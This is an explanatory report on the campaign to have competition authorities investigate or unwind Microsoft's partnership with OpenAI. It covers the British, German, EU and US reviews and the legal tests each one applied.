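# The campaign to undo Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

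## The deal and the demand to undo it

Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, have worked together since 2019 under agreements covering investment, cloud computing, licensing and revenue sharing. By the end of 2023 Microsoft had invested or promised about $13 billion, was the only company from which OpenAI could buy cloud computing, and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. From November 2023 the Open Markets Institute, a research and advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies, argued with allied groups in the United States and Europe that the partnership worked like a merger, although Microsoft had never bought OpenAI, and that competition authorities should investigate it and, if necessary, undo it. The British authority took fifteen months to decide that it had no jurisdiction, and by then the two companies had begun to loosen the terms on their own.

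Merger control law lets an authority review a merger and block it, attach conditions to it or, if it is already complete, undo it. Undoing a merger can mean forcing the buyer to sell its stake or cancelling particular contract terms. These powers apply only where one firm gains a certain degree of control over another, which varies by country. Microsoft had neither a majority of OpenAI's votes nor a director on its board, so the groups had to argue that the deal was a de facto merger, meaning that it gave Microsoft the practical power of an owner over OpenAI without a formal takeover.

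### The agreements of 2019 to 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, saying it needed capital to pay for computing. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion, and the two companies announced an exclusive computing partnership under which OpenAI would use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The fullest public account of the contracts is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a document from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with the confidential passages blacked out. The 2019 contracts made Microsoft solely responsible for turning the partnership's technology into products. They also let Microsoft appoint a director to the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which it never did.

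In September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Seven campaigning groups later questioned this step in Article 19's *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024). Microsoft made a second investment in OpenAI in March 2021. The CMA withheld the amount, but its published total of $13 billion leaves about $2 billion for that round.

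The largest round, $10 billion, came in January 2023, under contracts that run for about eight years, to 2030. OpenAI now had to buy all its computing from Microsoft, including for research, its own products and the interface (API) through which other firms build on its models. It also had to host those models on Azure alone. Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. The licence excluded some technology, including anything that counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most economically useful work at least as well as a person. Each company also received a share of the revenue that the other earned from the technology.

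The same contracts gave Microsoft much less control over how OpenAI was run. Microsoft could vote only on the usual protections for a financial investor, its unused right to a director ended, and a company wholly owned by the nonprofit continued to manage OpenAI. The CMA mentioned one further right that Microsoft held but redacted what it was. Fortune (2023), citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that much of the investment's value would come as Azure computing rather than money. Microsoft was therefore both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier under the same deal.

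Press reports gave two percentages for Microsoft's return, and the campaign repeated both. *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would hold a 49% stake, other investors another 49% and the nonprofit 2%. OpenAI would have to earn about $13.3 billion in profit to repay $10 billion at the 75% rate, and its revenue in 2022 was about $35 million. Two weeks later, a source told Fortune that Microsoft would instead receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached a fixed cap. The companies kept the contracts confidential, so outsiders could not tell which version was right.

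The cap let Microsoft say it owned no part of OpenAI. An ordinary shareholder owns a fraction of whatever a company becomes worth, but OpenAI's investors had a claim on profits only up to a set multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. In December 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told reporters that the company “does not own any portion of OpenAI” and had only a right to a share of profits (Bass and Nylen, 2023, *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder*).

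That is a fair reply to anyone who read the 49% as ownership, as some campaigners did. The British legal campaign group Foxglove wrote in *Microsoft's "partnership" with OpenAI* that Microsoft's money had bought it a 49% stake. After a later restructuring, OpenAI put Microsoft's holding at roughly 27%, or 32.5% excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. The reply is weaker on control, because a company can depend heavily on a supplier or lender that owns none of it, and British merger law takes such dependence into account.

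### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bass and Nylen reported that Microsoft, the largest investor, had no part in the decision and learned of it minutes before the announcement. Microsoft's contracts offered it little help because the nonprofit held full governance rights. Fortune (2023), which had reviewed investment documents, found that shareholders had limited protection from such a crisis.

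Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI laboratory. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The next morning Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would be replaced.

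In their submission to the CMA, the groups wrote that the episode showed the “arm's-length relationship” to be a fiction and that Microsoft “ultimately pulls the strings”. The episode is better evidence of influence than of control. A firm that controlled OpenAI would be unlikely to have learned of the dismissal at almost the same moment as the public. Microsoft also acted alongside OpenAI's staff and other investors to reverse the dismissal, so its pressure is hard to separate from theirs. Even so, Microsoft's offer to hire the staff strengthened their threat to leave. Few employers could have taken in a whole AI laboratory within days, and Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to the technology. Foxglove wrote that Microsoft had then appointed an almost entirely new board with itself as a member, which overstates what the record shows.

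Microsoft did obtain a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board. According to Bass and Nylen, its executives had argued over whether to accept a place because it might attract regulators, but decided that watching over the investment mattered more. OpenAI said the observer had no governing authority. But an observer hears confidential discussions, and the groups soon made that a separate complaint. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024.

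### What the groups asked for

Before the crisis, Open Markets had already called for such deals to be reversed. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), published on 15 November, two days before Altman's dismissal, proposed that governments separate the ownership of cloud computing from the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility. It also proposed “reversing” the platforms' efforts to control AI through mergers, investments and partnerships, but its list of actions did not single out any particular deal. In a letter of 4 December, which Tech Oversight (2023) published, Open Markets and its allies again raised structural separation, a rule that stops the owner of essential infrastructure from also owning businesses that depend on it.

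On 8 December the CMA invited comments on whether the partnership, or changes to it, had created a situation that it could review as a merger. In response, Max von Thun, the Open Markets Institute's Europe director, urged authorities in the press to “investigate and potentially unwind deals” to prevent monopolisation in AI, according to the institute's *Microsoft, OpenAI's partnership comes under antitrust scrutiny in the UK, US*. This tied unwinding to the Microsoft case, although von Thun spoke of deals in the plural and put investigation first.

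The formal letters and submissions of the next two months were more cautious. On 20 December Open Markets and 22 other groups, among them Public Citizen and Demand Progress, wrote to Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Jonathan Kanter, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Much of their argument concerned the board observer, who could learn OpenAI's plans and press Microsoft's view without a vote. They also suggested that large technology companies were taking minority stakes in AI firms to escape the scrutiny an outright purchase would bring. They asked the agencies to investigate the concentration of AI in the hands of these companies and take appropriate action under the antitrust laws, but did not ask them to undo the partnership.

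The submission to the CMA of 8 January 2024 is the most specific of the early texts. Its seven signatories included the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), Foxglove and the Mozilla Foundation as well as Open Markets and the free-expression group Article 19. They named six issues for the authority to look into:

- whether Microsoft let OpenAI compete independently for its own customers;
- whether Microsoft was driving OpenAI's innovation away from the course it would have taken alone or with other backers;
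- how far Microsoft had exclusive access to OpenAI's technology;
- whether privileged access gave Microsoft's own products an advantage that others could not overcome;
- whether Microsoft would make it hard for OpenAI to supply other firms;
- whether Microsoft was slowing or dropping its own AI development because it could use OpenAI's.

The groups listed 22 questions under these, asking, for instance, whether OpenAI had any tacit agreement not to compete with Microsoft, whether the exclusive arrangements had an end date, and what part Microsoft had played in OpenAI's change of legal form in 2019. They asked for an investigation into how the relationship worked in practice, beyond the wording of the contracts, but proposed no remedy.

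Ten groups sent a longer version to the European Commission on 30 January, with 24 questions and a legal argument that the British text lacked. In ICCL's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024), they argued that Microsoft had “decisive influence” over OpenAI, meaning the ability to determine or block its major business decisions, which is the EU's test for a merger. If the Commission disagreed, they argued, the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition (Article 101 of the EU treaty) would apply, because Microsoft and OpenAI presented themselves as separate companies. As in the British text, the only request was for an investigation.

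The demand grew stronger in October 2024, when von Thun and Hanley (2024), with support from Mozilla, published *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*. They called on governments to “nullify existing exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition”, and suggested that authorities could use the laws against anti-competitive agreements to investigate and potentially unwind partnerships between AI firms. They also suggested requiring cloud companies to serve every customer on equal terms, as railways and telephone companies have long had to do, so that deals reserving computing for a favoured partner would lose their effect. Von Thun and Hanley's main example was Microsoft and OpenAI. They cited an equity stake “reported to be close to 50%”, although Microsoft had denied ten months earlier that it held one.

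Nullifying Microsoft's exclusive contract with OpenAI would let OpenAI buy computing elsewhere and leave Microsoft's investment in place. Unwinding the partnership would be a much bigger step, because Microsoft could also lose its profit rights and its licence. In their passage on unwinding, von Thun and Hanley listed the statutes an authority might use but did not choose between these outcomes.

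### How the partnership might harm competition

The cloud exclusivity is the best documented part of the groups' case. Training and running large models takes a lot of computing, so a leading developer is a valuable customer for any cloud company. If OpenAI may buy only from Azure, Amazon and Google cannot bid for its business and Microsoft faces less pressure on price. The exclusivity was public knowledge, but its price and duration were not, so the groups could only ask how much of the investment consisted of computing and how OpenAI's rate compared with what other Azure customers paid.

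Von Thun and Hanley argued that such exclusivity probably pushes prices up, but they supported this only with an earlier law article by Hanley on exclusive dealing in general, and cited no figures on cloud prices. They made a more telling point by comparing the deal with Amazon's partnership with the AI developer Anthropic and Google's with another developer, Cohere, neither of which appeared to contain the same restriction. If so, a cloud company could back an AI developer without requiring exclusivity.

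Microsoft's privileged access to OpenAI's models could harm its rivals in cloud services, office software, operating systems and search. These companies may want to buy access to the models for their own products, and they are at a disadvantage if Microsoft gets the models earlier, on better terms or alone. The groups could point to the announcement of Microsoft's exclusive GPT-3 licence, and to Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI trained on public code from Microsoft's GitHub and that Microsoft then used in its GitHub Copilot assistant. They did not know whether the exclusivity extended to GPT-4, or whether Microsoft held the models' weights, the numerical values a model learns in training.

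The CMA later confirmed that Microsoft had an exclusive licence, though OpenAI could also sell its technology. Software companies could therefore buy access directly from OpenAI, but rival clouds could not host the models. The groups also worried that Microsoft learned OpenAI's commercial secrets by running its computers and sitting in on its board meetings. They could show that Microsoft was in a position to see such information, but not what it saw.

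The groups also questioned whether the two companies would remain willing to compete with each other. Competition lawyers speak of a "killer acquisition" when a large firm buys a small rival to shut its product down. In a "reverse killer acquisition", the buyer gives up its own product, or never builds one, because it can now use the smaller firm's. The groups' example was Cortana, a voice assistant for which Microsoft ended support in 2023. In January 2024 they asked which other products Microsoft had dropped and which teams it had cut since the partnership began. By October, von Thun and Hanley presented Cortana as an example of the harm already taking place, since Microsoft had retired it after launching its OpenAI-powered assistant, Copilot.

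The sequence is suggestive, but it was their only evidence. A company may retire an ageing assistant because better technology has arrived, whoever owns it. Microsoft also kept developing its own models, including the Turing family and the smaller Florence and Phi, which the CMA listed in its decision. It is harder to know whether Microsoft would have built a full competitor to GPT-4 without OpenAI, and Cortana's retirement is little evidence either way. The underlying concern had support outside the campaign. Jennifer Rie, an antitrust analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Bass and Nylen that the partnership would raise competition issues if Microsoft cut back its own research or if the investment kept OpenAI from working with Microsoft's rivals.

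The groups had the least evidence for their claim that Microsoft steered OpenAI's research. They inferred it from the November crisis, the profit share and OpenAI's need for Azure. As the CMA described the contracts, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, though senior people at the two companies were in regular contact. The groups were right that the contracts alone could not settle the matter, because a dependent company may anticipate its backer's wishes even when no clause requires it to. But they could not show that Microsoft steered the research without knowing what OpenAI would have done otherwise.

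The campaign and its opponents disagree chiefly about how the partnership affected competition. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) argues that such partnerships most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, with large platforms supplying capital and computing and developers supplying the models. On that view, Microsoft's money helped to create a competitor. The groups held that firms such as OpenAI might in time have threatened Microsoft, and that the partnership removed the threat. Both accounts depend on whether OpenAI could have found comparable backing on looser terms. The seven groups had not put that question to the CMA. In the version for Brussels three weeks later, ICCL and its co-signatories added it to the first item on their list, asking what other sources of finance OpenAI could have relied on.

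## How British, German and EU merger law judged Microsoft's influence

No European merger review considered whether the partnership harmed competition. The British, German and EU reviews all ended at an earlier step, in which the authority must show that a deal counts as a merger under its law. The British and German authorities accepted that Microsoft had real influence over OpenAI, but neither could act because Microsoft had gained it too early. EU law applies a stricter test, lasting control, and the European Commission concluded that Microsoft did not have such control.

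| Authority and date | Test | Finding | Why the review stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundeskartellamt (Germany), September 2023 | Did Microsoft gain material competitive influence, and did OpenAI have substantial activities in Germany? | Influence since 2019, or 2021 at the latest | OpenAI had no substantial activities in Germany until 2023, and Microsoft's influence had not grown since |
| European Commission, June 2024 | Did Microsoft gain decisive influence on a lasting basis? | No | Without control there was no merger to review |
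| CMA (UK), March 2025 | Did Microsoft move up from material influence to de facto control? | A high level of material influence, but no control | No new change of control, and too late to review the influence gained in 2019 |

### The British decision

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to influence another firm's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing its proposals. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice without a majority of votes. A controlling interest is full legal control. Reaching any level can count as a merger, and so can moving from a lower level to a higher one. The CMA wrote that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control, so it has to examine how a relationship works in practice as well as the contracts.

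Material influence alone could have made the deal reviewable. The CMA believed that Microsoft had held it since July 2019, and Microsoft accepted this during the inquiry. But the CMA must act on a completed merger within four months of completion or of learning the material facts. In 2019 it had chosen not to investigate because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new contracts in February 2023, and the CMA again declined to investigate, because it thought Microsoft probably already had material influence and the contracts had not changed this. By the end of 2023, only a change from material influence to de facto control could give it jurisdiction.

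Altman's dismissal and return suggested that such a step might have happened, and the CMA invited comments less than three weeks later. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry did not open until 4 March 2025, one day before the decision. The CMA did almost all of its work in the preliminary stage, while the companies were changing the terms it was examining.

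OpenAI also changed its account. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it made a new submission on Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. The CMA blacked out the details. In October OpenAI added that Microsoft had an incentive to use OpenAI's planned restructuring to increase its influence. OpenAI had reason to stress Microsoft's power because it still had to negotiate the restructuring, but the CMA could check both accounts against the companies' internal documents.

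Microsoft had few formal governance rights, but the CMA found from internal documents that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy. More recent events suggested that this influence had weakened. The nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent. OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion in a round that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks.

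Microsoft had stronger leverage through the computing it supplied to OpenAI. The CMA found that control of this supply let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct, the details of which the CMA redacted, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. This comes close to confirming the groups' complaint about cloud exclusivity, although outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was. Microsoft loosened the exclusivity in January 2025, but the CMA concluded that it could still use computing to exert a high degree of influence.

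The evidence on intellectual property was more mixed. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built a product on OpenAI's API instead. In the same period, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content to let that deal proceed. In August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise. Microsoft told the CMA that this product was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

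The CMA judged Microsoft to be "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. It found that the board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the petition. Microsoft gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and they were not decisive. The CMA rejected the groups' claim that Microsoft had controlled events from behind the scenes, but agreed that its offer to hire OpenAI's staff had mattered.

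The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft exerts "a high level of material influence" and uses it to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. Microsoft could not determine those plans, because OpenAI had found new investors, other sources of computing and commercial partners even where this did not suit Microsoft.

The length of the inquiry may have affected the result. The CMA relied especially on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft had announced the main one only six weeks before the decision. The CMA found that Microsoft did not "currently" control OpenAI, and concluded from this that there had been no change of control. It did not separately address whether Microsoft had held de facto control in 2023 or 2024, when the exclusivity was still in full force. An earlier decision would have been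 harder, though nothing in the published text shows that the outcome would have been different.

The CMA also said that its lack of jurisdiction was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. Its reasons for investigating had been close to those of the groups: rivals' access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI's importance as a customer for AI computing, and the overlap between the two companies' models and chatbots. Because it lacked jurisdiction, the CMA never had to decide whether any of this had reduced competition.

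### The German decision

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, finished its review before the campaign began. Its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) dates the decision to 23 September, eight weeks before Altman's dismissal.

The deal had to meet two conditions to fall under German merger control. First, Microsoft needed material competitive influence over OpenAI, a lower bar than control. The Bundeskartellamt assumed in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* that Microsoft had gained this influence in 2019, or at the latest in 2021. Second, because the case depended on the value of the investment, OpenAI needed substantial activities in Germany, and it had none until 2023. The January 2023 investment could still have counted if it had strengthened the existing link, but the authority examined the new terms and found no basis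 for assuming that it had.

The Bundeskartellamt said it would have to re-examine the case if Microsoft's influence grew. It added that the two companies' cooperation had to comply with ordinary competition law because they did not count as affiliated.

### The Commission's review

On 9 January 2024 the European Commission announced in *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024) that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment as a merger. It also invited comments on competition in generative AI. The groups responded that Microsoft had decisive influence over OpenAI. Stolton (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* that by April the Commission had decided against a formal merger investigation.

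Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed this in a speech on 28 June (reproduced in IEU Monitoring, 2024). She said that the January 2023 investment, Altman's dismissal and return, and Microsoft's observer seat had prompted the review. The key question was whether Microsoft had acquired control "on a lasting basis", and the Commission had concluded that it had not. She gave little of the reasoning for that conclusion. Three months later, in *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024), who work in the Commission's competition department, called the conclusion preliminary and said the department was keeping the partnership under close scrutiny.

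Even if the partnership gave Microsoft control of OpenAI, the Commission would probably have needed a member state to refer the January 2023 deal to it. Bologa (2026) explains in *AI Antitrust* that the Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU turnover. OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2022 was far below that.

### Challenging exclusivity without a merger

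In the same speech, Vestager turned to the EU's antitrust rules, which apply whether or not one company controls another. The Commission had sent information requests to Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok in March 2024. It was now sending further questions about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI to find out whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission was sending these questions to Microsoft's rivals.

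The law firm Bristows had pointed out that the Commission could apply Article 101, the ban on restrictive agreements that the groups had cited, even if it had no jurisdiction over a merger. The finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI strengthens a case under Article 101, because the ban does not cover arrangements inside a single corporate group. The Commission would have to show that the exclusivity restricted competition, for instance by preventing rival cloud providers from supplying OpenAI or hosting its models. The companies could reply that the agreement's benefits outweighed the harm. Kowalski and colleagues list several benefits that might count, including a better product from combining two firms' skills and lower costs where an input is scarce. They add that such partnerships can help competition when they grant no exclusive rights.

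Article 102 bans a dominant company from abusing its position, so the Commission would first have to prove that Microsoft was dominant in a particular market. That could be difficult in cloud computing, where Amazon and Google are also strong. Article 101 makes an unlawful clause void, which is close to what von Thun and Hanley meant by nullifying exclusive partnerships.

It is unclear what came of the Commission's questions. In September 2024, Kowalski and colleagues wrote that the department was still looking into partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, August 2026) surveys AI deals and competition cases, and lists EU cases against Meta and Google but none over the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI.

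### The case against intervention

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, thought Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) should have left the deal alone. In its *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft’s Partnership*, ITIF argued that the companies remained distinct and that Microsoft had no corporate control over OpenAI. As evidence, it noted that the board had dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, and the CMA later gave weight to this fact. ITIF was right about the outcome, but UK law also covers influence that comes from finance or supply, and Microsoft conceded that it had material influence.

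ITIF also argued that the partnership did no harm because Microsoft and OpenAI were not direct competitors. Microsoft had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own AI projects with few results, so it had no comparable product to give up. This answers the groups' point about Cortana well for at least the early years of the partnership, but it is weaker for 2023, when OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise to Microsoft's customers. ITIF also noted that any developer could use OpenAI's models through the API, but that did not help rival clouds, which could not host the models.

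ITIF also argued that the benefits outweighed any harm, because Microsoft had supplied the computing OpenAI needed and the models would probably not exist in their present form without it. That is plausible, but OpenAI's need for a large backer does not mean the backer needed exclusivity in return. ITIF's remaining objections, on policy grounds, were that intervention would discourage other technology partnerships and that the CMA should leave two American companies to American regulators.

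### Does merger law have a gap?

By Vaithyanathan's count, authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023, and nearly all fell outside merger law. Vaithyanathan's explanation is that merger law depends on control, while large technology companies build up power over AI developers through minority stakes, computing contracts and access to boards. As in the OpenAI case, the CMA found that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral or Amazon's with Anthropic. Brazil's authority reached similar conclusions on three deals in 2026.

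Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer, is one of the eight but fits the argument badly. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. Vaithyanathan treats Brazil's decision to review this deal as the one exception, but the CMA also accepted jurisdiction and cleared the deal on its merits. The Bundeskartellamt (2024) called it a de facto takeover, and according to Kowalski and colleagues the Commission also regarded it as a merger. Authorities can therefore treat a deal as a merger despite its unusual legal form when one company absorbs another's staff and market position, but they find it much harder to act when the developer stays in business and depends on its backer.

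The control test explains the EU result on OpenAI, but not the British and German ones. British and German law both cover influence well short of control, and both authorities found that Microsoft had such influence. The main obstacle was timing. Microsoft had gained its influence in 2019, when OpenAI had little or no business in either country, and neither authority considered its later investments a large enough increase in that influence.

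Rules based on a young company's size can also allow a full takeover to avoid automatic review. Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $12.93 billion. Bologa notes that Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million, too little for an automatic EU review. In a letter on the Open Markets Institute's European website, ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate. Nvidia's earlier purchase of the Israeli company Run:ai also fell below the threshold, but the Commission reviewed it. Nvidia challenged that review, and the EU's highest court is due to rule on the challenge in December 2026.

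Vaithyanathan acknowledges that a test broad enough to catch scattered influence would also catch ordinary investment. A narrower change would let an authority review an early stake later, once the developer had grown. British and German authorities could then have reviewed Microsoft's 2019 investment. But investors would face the risk of a forced sale for years after a deal, and ITIF's warning about discouraging partnerships would be more persuasive.

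### Other powers over Microsoft

The EU has used its antitrust rules against Microsoft over a different product. In September 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's commitments to separate its Teams messaging app from the Office suite. Newsday reported that the commitments would bind the company for up to ten years. The Commission can also act faster than it did in that long-running case. In June 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) announced an order requiring Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants, including ChatGPT.

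Microsoft's cloud business may soon come under the Digital Markets Act, which places standing obligations on companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026) reported in June that the Commission thought Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services should receive that status. The designation was still only a prospect on 4 December, when Hale (2026) wrote about it in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. The obligations can extend to AI features built into a designated service, so they might affect how Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on Azure. But Vaithyanathan points out that the Act has no rules on minority stakes or on the computing contracts that tie a developer to its backer.

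Britain's CMA opened an investigation in 2026 into whether Microsoft has strategic market status, a designation for companies with entrenched power in a particular digital activity. If the CMA designates Microsoft, it can set rules for the company's conduct in that activity. Those rules could cover OpenAI's technology built into Microsoft's products, but they would not reopen the question of whether Microsoft controls OpenAI.

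## The US inquiry and the lawsuits

US law avoids the timing problem that ended the British and German reviews, because the government can challenge the purchase of a partial stake many years later. The FTC began with a study of the partnership. The lawsuits came from ChatGPT subscribers, who challenged the cloud exclusivity, and from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competing AI developer.

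### The FTC's study

On 25 January 2024, five weeks after Open Markets and its allies had written to the US agencies, the FTC sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted information on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers from companies even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It may publish what it learns, but it must protect trade secrets. To cancel a contract or force the sale of a stake, the FTC would have to bring a separate case.

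The orders covered much of what the groups wanted authorities to ask. Each company had to hand over its agreements and explain the reasons for them. It had to describe any influence over its partner's product launches, prices and hiring, and supply its senior managers' analyses of how the deal affected competition. The FTC also asked for anything the companies had given to other governments investigating the same matters.

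The FTC published its staff's findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on 17 January 2025. To protect confidential information, the staff attributed many findings to "at least one" partnership without naming it. The figures for Microsoft and OpenAI came from public sources. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, including a reported $750 million in October 2024, and could receive up to $92 billion of OpenAI's profits, nearly seven times its investment. The staff knew of no public disclosure that explained the nature of Microsoft's ownership.

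Internal documents showed that some of the five companies saw a full takeover of the developer by its cloud partner as possible, although others were less receptive. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. On Microsoft, the staff pointed to its former observer seat on OpenAI's board and to a director who had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. That director was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

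The staff also explained why OpenAI might find it hard to leave Azure even without an exclusive contract. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move its services there, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later. Microsoft had also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. Cancelling the exclusivity, as von Thun and Hanley proposed, would therefore have given OpenAI the right to use other clouds, but would not have made a quick switch practical.

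In all three partnerships, the developer committed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the FTC staff called circular spending. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. The public figure for OpenAI was only "billions", so the groups still could not tell how much of its investment Microsoft would get back as payment for computing. One cloud company noted internally that building computing capacity for its partner carried little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money.

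Some of the anonymous evidence supported the groups' fear of a reverse killer acquisition better than Cortana had. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. But at least one cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which suggests that a partnership can also help an investor become a rival. Because the companies are unnamed, neither document shows what Microsoft intended.

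The groups had also worried about the flow of confidential information, and the staff found that it was occurring. At least one cloud company received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. The published text does not identify the companies.

The staff used this evidence to identify three risks to watch. A cloud company might favour its partner when computing power was scarce, and one had written in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups. Contracts and technical barriers might tie a developer to one cloud. A cloud company might also use its partner's secrets to build competing products. The staff stressed that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. They wrote that, to measure the effect on competition, the agency would need facts from companies outside the study.

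### What Ferguson and Holyoak accepted

Two of the FTC's commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but dissented from the section on risks. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called that section speculation and told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and that the staff had admitted this. His criticism of the forecasts is reasonable, but it does not undermine the description of the contracts.

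Ferguson also came close to the groups' central argument. He wrote that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the large technology companies' dominance, and that the FTC must make sure those companies did not blunt that threat by controlling AI developers. But he warned that hasty regulation could strangle the technology or drive it abroad.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, said the study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future work instead examine whether contracts between such companies might lead to products that restrict free speech.

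Three days after the statements appeared, President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC, with control of its agenda. Ferguson had rejected even the staff's tentative account of the risks, so the study was a weak basis for a case against Microsoft. But his statement left room for a case if the agency gathered better evidence.

The FTC had another way to get such evidence. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the agency had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft's cloud business, software licensing and AI products. In March 2025, it reported that the investigation was continuing under Ferguson. The FTC normally keeps such investigations confidential unless it sues, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far this one has gone or whether it covers the OpenAI contracts.

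### What the government would have to prove

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans a company from acquiring all or part of another company's shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, even if the buyer does not gain control. In *United States v. du Pont* (1957), the Supreme Court applied it to a 23% stake in General Motors that the chemical company du Pont had bought between 1917 and 1919. The government did not sue until 1949, but the court held that the government could act whenever the stake threatened competition. In 1961 the court ordered du Pont to sell the stake.

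Like Microsoft, du Pont also owned part of a company that bought from it. Du Pont supplied General Motors with paint and fabrics for its cars, and the court concluded that the shareholding had helped du Pont win and keep that business. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, roughly 27% after OpenAI's restructuring, is slightly larger than du Pont's was. Before the restructuring, Microsoft could have argued that a capped right to profits was not a share at all. The government might have replied that Microsoft's exclusive licence counted as an asset, but that argument is less convincing because OpenAI had kept identical rights to the technology.

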